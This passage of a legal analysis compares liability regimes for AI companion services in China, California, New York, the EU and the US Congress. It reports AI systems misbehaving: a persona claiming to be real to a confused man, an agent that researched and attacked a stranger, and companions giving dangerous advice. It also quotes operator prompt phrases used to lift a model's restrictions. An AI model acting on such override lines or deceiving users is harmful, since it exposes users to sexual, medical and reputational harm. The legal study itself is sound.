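In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced one of them to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

The main evidence was the defendants' instructions to the model, which included the phrases "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court treated these phrases as proof of intent and found that the defendants had used the instructions to get past the model's own restrictions. The defendants had also promoted the app by ranking popular characters and rewarding the people who wrote them. Their review process checked only the characters' backgrounds, not what users or the model wrote.

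Investigators took a random sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them (29%) as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample supports the finding that obscene chat was normal among paying customers, but it does not show how common such chat was among the other 92,000 or so accounts.

The defendants said they had written the instructions to make conversations livelier and more emotional, not to produce pornography. The defence also pointed to testimony that users had actively drawn out the obscene replies, and argued that private conversations did little harm to society. On appeal, the defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang asked for expert witnesses and for experiments to show whether the same instructions would necessarily produce pornography.

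That experiment would have tested the wrong thing. A language model can answer the same message in different ways, so hardly any instruction makes a particular reply inevitable. Sending the model the same user messages with and without the permissive lines would be more useful. If obscene replies became rare without those lines, the defendants had contributed a great deal, even though users had asked for such replies. Press reports of the appeal do not mention such a test.

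The trial court found that the defendants had played a decisive role in producing the content. It cited China's general rules on generative AI, under which a service provider is responsible as a producer for what its system generates.

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, dealt with the same defence more fully in a case that Legal Daily (2026) reported. Six people had rewritten a model's instructions to defeat its safety limits and sold sexual chats and pictures through ready-made characters. They argued that customers chose the character and typed the commands. The court found that the defendants had real control over the output because customers could act only within a framework the defendants had built in advance. It imposed prison terms of between three years one month and three years ten months, and nobody appealed.

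Zhu Zhanglin, the Yuyao judge, also said that sentencing courts should distinguish private exchanges from public distribution and allow for how easily AI inflates the number of items. The group had generated more than 370,000 still pictures but taken in only about $24,000. A court that based sentences on the number of files would treat the group like a very large publisher.

### Producing or disseminating

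The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the Alien Chat appeal on 14 January 2026, adjourned to consider the request for experts, and held a second hearing on 21 May. In its final judgment on 3 December, the court kept both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit, Beijing News (2026) reported.

Officials had disagreed about the right offence from the start. Police detained one defendant for producing obscene materials, prosecutors charged dissemination, and the trial court changed the charge back to production. The court accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the features of dissemination. The disagreement resembles the American argument about hosts, because only the production charge requires the defendant to have made the material.

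Beijing News learned the result from a defendant's family, and the Yangtse Evening Post learned it from Zhou. Neither reported why the appeal court added dissemination. The court may have decided that sending a reply to a single customer counts as dissemination, which would affect every companion app in China. Or it may have based the finding on the rankings and rewards, which would affect far fewer. The unchanged sentences don't show which, because Chinese law lists dissemination under the same offence as the original conviction, and an appeal court generally can't increase a sentence when only the defendants have appealed.

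Nothing in these reports suggests that prosecutors pursued the developers of the overseas models. The finding that the defendants had to override the models' restrictions would have helped those developers, because it shows they had tried to prevent this use.

### The rules on human-like AI services

The criminal cases concerned operators who had removed safeguards. China now also has rules on which safeguards a companion service must have. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of these rules on 27 December 2025. On 10 April 2026, it and four other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July.

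The draft measures covered any service that imitated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with the public. The final version covers such a service only if the emotional interaction is continuing, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). It therefore doesn't cover an airline's refund chatbot. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples of covered services, so the measures might well apply to a service like Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot.

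The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when they showed signs of addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide or self-harm, a staff member had to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. The final text differs from the draft in places, but Latham & Watkins confirms that it includes measures against addiction, safety assessments and extra protection for children and elderly people.

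A provider that has to step in during a crisis must monitor conversations for talk of suicide, at least with software, which leaves its users with less privacy. The provider will also find it harder to plead ignorance if it misses something, whereas Replika's maker could plausibly say that it had known nothing of Jaswant Singh Chail's plan.

The final measures are stricter on minors than the draft, which would have let them use companionship services with a guardian's consent. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reported that the final version bans virtual romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors. Under that rule, the romantic conversations that Sewell Setzer allegedly had at 14 would have been a breach even without proof that they had made him ill.

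In *Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services*, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the measures' test for who is vulnerable is too simple and should take users' mental state into account. Chail's psychosis and Thongbue Wongbandue's confusion support their argument. But a company would have to collect or infer health information to apply such a test.

### Providers, app stores and creators

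The provider has most of the duties because it designs the service and can see the conversations. The draft gave app stores the narrower job of checking that a companion app had completed its safety assessment and official filing, and of refusing, suspending or removing apps that broke the rules. Stores could do this without reading any chats. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). A declaration shows that a developer has promised to comply, but the store still has to check whether the developer does.

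Responsibility is less clear when several companies are involved in one character. Dong and Wang say the measures do not define clearly enough who is regulated, and call for separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That would help a studio that rents a model, because it may not know now which safeguards it can leave to the model's developer.

Users who write characters felt the effects first. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's biggest chatbots, withdrew user-created characters before the measures took effect (Stanciuc, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, 2026). This was predictable, since the companies must answer for characters they did not design. The withdrawal also harmed some of the people the rules were meant to protect. The Associated Press reported that one woman cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend (*Chinese users of AI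 companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, ABC News, 2026).

### Digital hosts in live shopping

Some synthetic personas in China sell goods in livestream e-commerce, an industry with more than 4.5 trillion yuan ($644 billion) in annual sales. Rules that took effect on 1 February 2026 cover AI-generated hosts for the first time, according to Zhang's *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (2026). Whoever runs the broadcast must label an AI-generated host and keep reminding viewers that it is AI-generated, so a line on a profile page, like the one that described Lil Miquela as a robot, would not be enough.

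Under the *Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Live-streaming E-commerce* (2025), only a natural person can be a "live marketing person", the term for a presenter who promotes goods. A digital host therefore has no duties of its own, which makes it hard to blame the character. The duties of the "live room operator" fall on whoever opened the broadcast channel and on anyone who runs it for someone else. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in their analysis of the measures that an agency operating a brand's channel therefore can't avoid these duties by saying that it only provides a service.

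On 3 April 2026 the internet regulator also published draft rules on "digital virtual humans" in general. In a guide for retailers, the lawyer Huang Chunlin explains that the draft covers virtual figures that imitate human appearance, whether software or a person controls them. He includes cartoon figures among the types retailers use. On that reading, the draft would cover FN Meka, even though a human performed the vocals.

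### Comparison with the American question

In an American court, the company in the He X case would invoke Section 230 and argue that users had supplied the name and photographs that made the companion unlawful. He X could answer that the training feature had materially contributed to the imitation, but he might lose. The Beijing court gave more weight to what the company had designed the feature to do.

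In the United States, Section 230 can protect a host that ignores a complaint, while a Chinese host generally has to act on a valid notice to keep its protection. Meta's users had made unauthorised celebrity chatbots much like the He X companions. Under the Beijing ruling, Meta might have been liable for these chatbots even if it had deleted them all on request.

The Fudan University researcher Xin (2026) argues in *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* that American policy treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide how to relate to it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese policy assumes that users are vulnerable and expects designers to build social values into the product. This describes the Chinese rules fairly but makes the American position look too uniform. The judge in Garcia's suit against Character.AI let claims over the app's design continue,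 and New Mexico won a court order against romantic chatbot conversations with minors.

The Alien Chat instructions would also cause trouble for an operator in the United States, because the company wrote them and could hardly blame users for them. The bigger difference is that Garcia had to connect the design of an app to her son's death, while the Shanghai prosecutors did not have to show that any user had come to harm. They had to prove obscene content, a profit motive and a large enough quantity. American free speech law would make it very difficult to imprison a developer for private written conversations between software and consenting adults. In China, operators now have a strong reason to refuse such conversations, even when adult customers ask for them, and probably to refuse much lawful romance as well.

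## New liability laws in California, New York and the European Union

China listed the duties of AI companion services in advance, so its regulators can act before a character hurts somebody. New York and California passed laws on AI companions in 2025. The European Union instead rewrote its general rules on defective products, and the new rules cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The table also includes AB 316, a California statute on what an AI company may argue in court.

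| Law | Who owes the duty | What the claimant must prove | Who can sue | What the defendant pays | Who mostly escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | The operator of a companion service | A breach, and an injury that resulted from it | The injured person | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Model developers and character creators |
| California AB 316 | Creates no new duty | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Anyone with such a claim | Whatever the underlying claim allows | Nobody, if the only excuse is that the AI acted alone |
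| New York's companion law | The operator | A missing safety protocol or notice | The state attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day | Model developers |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker of the product and the maker of a defective component | A defect, a listed type of damage, and a link between them | The injured person | Compensation for the damage | Most platforms, and non-commercial open-source authors |

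### California's companion law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", is capable of meeting a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because a chatbot need only be "capable" of meeting those needs, the law could cover a general assistant that its maker never advertised as a companion.

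The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover Air Canada's chatbot. It also excludes some voice assistants, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. Tessa is harder to classify, because giving people exercises to prevent eating disorders may or may not count as meeting a social need. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may disagree even about when repeated contact with a customer becomes "sustained".

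The California Legislature defines an operator as anyone who offers Californian users a platform for talking to companion chatbots. Character.AI, Luka and Meta clearly fit that definition. A company that only rents out its model does not, and neither does a hobbyist who writes a character on somebody else's app. It is less clear who counts as the operator of a persona like Wren, the invented nurse who answers private messages on a social network. The studio runs Wren, but the network may also qualify, because the law defines a platform roughly as a place where users can talk to a chatbot.

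The operator must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It may not offer the chatbot to users without a protocol to stop it from producing material about suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish the details of this protocol and refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service.

Thongbue Wongbandue died in New Jersey before this law existed, but his case shows a weakness in the disclosure rule. Meta could have argued that a reasonable person would have noticed the small "AI" label under Billie's name, and the test makes no allowance for a user's stroke or confusion. However, Billie's claim to be real would have been good evidence that the label was not enough.

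When operators know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. This wording would not clearly prohibit much of the written romantic role-play that Meta's internal standards once allowed with children.

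The word "know" leaves another gap, because an operator that never asks for a user's age can say it didn't know. The Italian authority, by contrast, fined Luka partly for failing to find out users' ages.

Someone who suffers an injury from a violation can ask for a court order, damages and legal fees. The fees may matter most, since few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth $1,000. A claimant doesn't have to persuade the court that an app is a product or that its maker owed a duty of care, both of which Megan Garcia had to argue. But the claimant must still show that the missing notice or protocol caused the injury. A family would have to show, for example, that a crisis referral would probably have made a difference.

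The law also doesn't define what counts as one violation. Suppose a teenager talks to a companion for six hours straight every day for a month and never sees a reminder. The minimum would be $60,000 if each of the 60 missed reminders counts as a violation, but $1,000 if the whole month counts as one.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. A company that has reported thousands of referrals will find it hard to argue in court that it could not have foreseen that some users would be suicidal. Complying with SB 243 does not protect an operator from other claims, because the law's remedies add to those under existing law.

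### The 2026 amendment

California expanded the law on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119. The bill is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bill sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

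The new law largely closes the gap over age. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). When it takes effect, the bill will also rewrite the section of SB 243 that contains the rules on disclosure, self-harm and minors (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them.

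According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child or parent can sue the operator for harm that a violation causes, and public prosecutors can also enforce the law. Families can sue only over violations involving crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and prohibited outputs, according to a summary from the California State Senate. Operators must also undergo independent audits, and the state attorney general receives the findings. A family's lawyers would want to see those findings, since Garcia never got far enough to examine Character.AI's records.

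OpenAI supported the law. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), said that companies that pay for safeguards generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. That is a sensible commercial reason, but McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were also trying to shape state chatbot rules so that some of their key products would be exempt. An exemption can help a company more than a weak duty would, because the rest of the law doesn't apply to products outside its definition of a companion.

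### The excuse that California has abolished

AB 316, a short provision of California's Civil Code, has applied since January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. The law is not specific to personas. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) also discusses self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis.

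The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still bring any other affirmative defence, including evidence that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. It can also offer evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. Finally, it can argue that the claimant has not proved the case, because AB 316 doesn't create a new claim or lighten the burden of proof.

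Wren's studio could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that Wren acted autonomously when it recommended that a follower stop taking heart medication. The studio could still blame the model developer for supplying a model that gave such advice, or the follower for acting on it. But it could not ask the jury to assign a share of the fault to Wren, because the statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and Wren is neither.

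Defendants will probably try to revive the old excuse by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. AB 316 bars them from arguing that "the model acted on its own", but not from making the very similar argument that "nobody could have predicted what the model would do". A court can distinguish the two by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. The studio may have had no way to predict the exact sentence about the tablets, but it could easily have predicted that a character posing as a nurse would give medical advice.

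AB 316 will probably have a modest practical effect. Air Canada lost its case without any such statute. The law would not have helped Mark Walters, who lacked evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and someone like Robby Starbuck would still have to prove actual malice. It would be most useful against someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, whose main explanation was that the agent had written the attack by itself.

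### New York's companion law

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025, before SB 243. It prohibits operating or providing an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025).

The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a long one, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026). This duty covers adults and doesn't depend on whether a reasonable person would be misled, so it would suit a confused adult better than California's rule does. Wongbandue's exchange with Billie was short, so the three-hour reminder would have been little use to him, and the law's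 effect would have depended almost entirely on how prominent the first notice was.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's AI companion law. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. An operator that ignored the law for 100 days could owe $1.5 million even if it injured nobody. An injured user would receive none of that money and would have to bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, in which the operator's breach of the law might help to show carelessness.

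New York legislators have also worked on a bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, that would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. They amended it more than once at the third-reading stage.

In December 2025 a presidential order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate trade or free speech. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out that the order can't override state law the way an act of Congress can. It is unclear whether the task force or anyone else has sued over SB 243, AB 316 or the New York law. A notice that a chatbot is not human seems fairly safe from a free speech challenge, because it is short and factual. California's new limits on what chatbots may say to minors are a more likely target, and Parsons expects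 lawsuits if states pass more restrictive laws.

### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. The injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive lists, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

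Software is a product under the directive, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, so Character.AI's argument that it provided a service would fail in Europe. But under the directive's recitals, information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A company could therefore argue, as in the American mushroom case, that Wren's advice was only information.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules in 2021. It held that a printed Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot is different because the software itself composes the advice for one user. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits a harmful reply quite well. The claimant seems to have the better argument,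 though a court could still treat the words separately from the program that produced them.

Warnings help a company less than they helped OpenAI against Walters. According to the recitals, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe simply by listing everything that could go wrong. Courts must also consider the needs of the group the product is for and how people, including children, can be expected to misuse it. A manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This goes further than AB 316 because it covers unpredictability as well as autonomy.

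#### Makers, suppliers and platforms

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or who has someone else design it and sells it under their own name. The studio behind Wren would qualify even if it had written no code. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative in the EU can also be liable. That may not help someone with a claim against a Californian company that supplies its app directly over the internet and has appointed no representative.

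The model developer is liable if a defect in its model made the finished persona defective, provided the studio built the model in or agreed to its use. The claimant doesn't have to show that the developer helped with the integration, as Garcia tried to do with Google. The developer of a sound model is not liable, even if it helped with the integration, unless it also counts as a maker of the finished product. A developer also has a defence if the problem lay in the studio's design. It would use that defence against a claim over Wren's nurse story, since the studio invented the story.

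A platform that makes the persona is liable like any other manufacturer, so Meta would have no special protection for a character like Billie. A platform that merely lets traders sell to consumers is liable only if its presentation of the product would lead an average consumer to think the product came from the platform or a trader under its control. Even then, a platform such as an app store could avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU or the supplier within a month of the injured person's request. A social network that only hosts a persona's posts would usually fall outside this rule.

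#### Injuries that count

The directive covers death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health" and some damage to property and data. The psychological damage must affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. A user of a companion app who develops a diagnosed depressive illness could claim, but one who is heartbroken for a week after the company withdraws a character could not.

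Financial loss alone, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability under the directive. Defamation is not on the list of covered damage either. Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for tickets, and Starbuck, whose reputation was damaged, would therefore need another legal basis for their claims. A woman whom Grok had undressed in a picture could not claim under the directive for the humiliation itself, but she might have a claim if she became ill as a result, because the directive protects any injured person, not just the product's users.

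#### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants in the earlier American cases repeatedly lacked documents. In Europe, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible will be able to ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand.

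If the company doesn't hand over the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the EU's new ban on nudification tools might count, if a court accepts that the ban is a product safety rule.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If a product is so complex that the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving a defect or the causal link even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the unproven element is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works internally. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

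In the hypothetical case of the guard wounded at Windsor, these rules would require Luka to disclose which filters were running and what they did when Jaswant Singh Chail mentioned assassination. If Luka refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. Luka could still use the dates of Chail's plan to rebut any presumption that the defect caused the guard's injury.

#### Updates and open-source software

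The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market before 9 December 2026. An existing persona can still come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it, because the modified version counts as a new product. Where no specific safety rule sets the threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and must also increase the danger or change its nature. A new hairstyle for a companion would not qualify, but Tessa's upgrade from prewritten replies to generative AI is a very good example of a change that would.

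A manufacturer that keeps control of its software can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after launch. Companies that run a model on their own servers nearly always have that control. They could still use the "development risk" defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although EU member states may restrict this defence.

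The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a studio builds such software into a paid companion, the studio, not the volunteers who wrote it, is liable for its defects. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a large company that publishes model weights. A court would have to decide whether the company's licence gives users enough freedom to count as open source, and whether a free release that promotes a paid service is a commercial activity.

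The directive would probably not cover the MJ Rathbun case, because of both who could be held liable and the type of harm. OpenClaw was free, MJ Rathbun's operator was apparently not running a business, and Scott Shambaugh's complaint was about his reputation.

### National laws and the directive that never passed

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they may not make the rules stricter or looser unless the directive allows it. The deadline matters to claimants because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Anyone planning a claim in 2027 will need to check the law of the country concerned.

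The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose claims fall outside the Product Liability Directive, such as defamation claims, therefore depend on national rules of evidence.

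### Who pays when the operator is bankrupt

The directive makes companies liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can collect the whole amount from any one of them. Suppose a companion persona gives a user dangerous advice, and the resulting injury costs €100,000. A court holds three companies liable and assigns 60% of the fault to the operator, 30% to the model developer and 10% to the supplier of a safety filter that failed.

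The user sues the developer, which has the most money, and collects €100,000. If the operator is solvent, the developer can then recover €60,000 from the operator and €10,000 from the filter supplier, so it bears only its own €30,000 share.

If the operator is bankrupt and pays nothing, the user still collects €100,000 from the developer. The directive leaves it to national law how the companies divide the missing €60,000. In Germany and France, the solvent companies generally share it in proportion to their responsibility. The developer's share of responsibility is three times the filter supplier's, so the developer bears another €45,000 and the filter supplier another €15,000.

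| | Operator solvent | Operator bankrupt, joint and several liability | Operator bankrupt, each pays only its own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator pays | €60,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Model developer pays | €30,000 | €75,000 | €30,000 |
| Filter supplier pays | €10,000 | €25,000 | €10,000 |
| User receives | €100,000 | €100,000 | €40,000 |

Under joint and several liability, if one liable company goes bankrupt, the others bear the loss instead of the injured person. Since Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, model developers have had good reason to ask whether a small companion start-up carries insurance before signing a contract with it.

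The user gets this protection only if another company is liable. If the court found that the model was sound and only the persona's design was dangerous, the developer would owe nothing. If the filter was sound as well, the user would have only a claim in the operator's bankruptcy. Member states may set up compensation schemes for people in that position, but the directive doesn't require them to.

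Contracts can change how the companies finally divide the compensation among themselves, but they can't reduce what the user receives. For instance, an operator may agree not to recover money from a small software company. If the filter supplier had such an agreement and the solvent operator paid the user in full, the operator could recover €30,000 from the developer and would bear the other €70,000 itself.

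### Proposals in the US Congress

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would divide liability differently. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*.

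A deployer, usually the operator in these cases, would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The federal bill would make the developer the main defendant, whereas California's SB 243 puts its duties on the operator.

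In Wren's case, the studio invented the nurse but didn't retrain the model. If a court decided that writing a character's instructions was not a substantial modification, the studio might be dismissed from the case while the developer stayed in it. Congress could prevent this odd result by stating that a deployer is responsible for the personality it gives a model.

The bill would allow four years to sue and would cover harm that happened before it became law. It would also restrict unfair contract terms that waive liability. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so stricter state protections might survive. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced, which means it had not yet passed a committee.

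Hawley's GUARD Act has got further, passing the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It then still needed to pass the full Senate and the House. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves or others. The bill is mainly a list of prohibitions and would not settle how a studio and a developer should share the cost of an injury.

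The two chambers also disagree about children's online safety more generally. The House passed a package by a large majority in late June 2026, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of which address chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

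### What a developer can foresee

AI companies and their defenders object that a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. One model may write tax letters, tutor children and play many invented characters, and its developer will never hear of most of these uses. Making the developer liable for all of them could raise prices or lead it to refuse small customers. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another bill Senator Hawley had recently introduced would hold back American AI and the economy.

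The usual reply is that developers can limit how their models are used even if they can't predict every use. A developer can forbid medical or companion use in its contract, require age checks, and close the accounts of customers who break the terms. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests whatever character it is playing. The Alien Chat defendants had to override such restrictions.

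Both methods have gaps. A contract that forbids companion apps does little if the developer never checks what its customers build, and it doesn't bind an injured user. Refusals can fail, and they can block harmless fiction. Both methods are weakest for downloaded weights, because the developer can't withdraw them or see how people use them.

European law accepts part of the objection, since it bases liability on reasonably foreseeable use, not every possible use. But the recitals define such use to include lawful and "readily predictable human behaviour", and the development risk defence depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the company knew. After several years of companion apps, a developer can hardly claim that it did not expect lonely people to confide in a character, or sick people to ask one for advice. A developer could more convincingly claim that it did not expect,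 at least the first time, an agent to research a stranger and attack him over a rejected piece of code.
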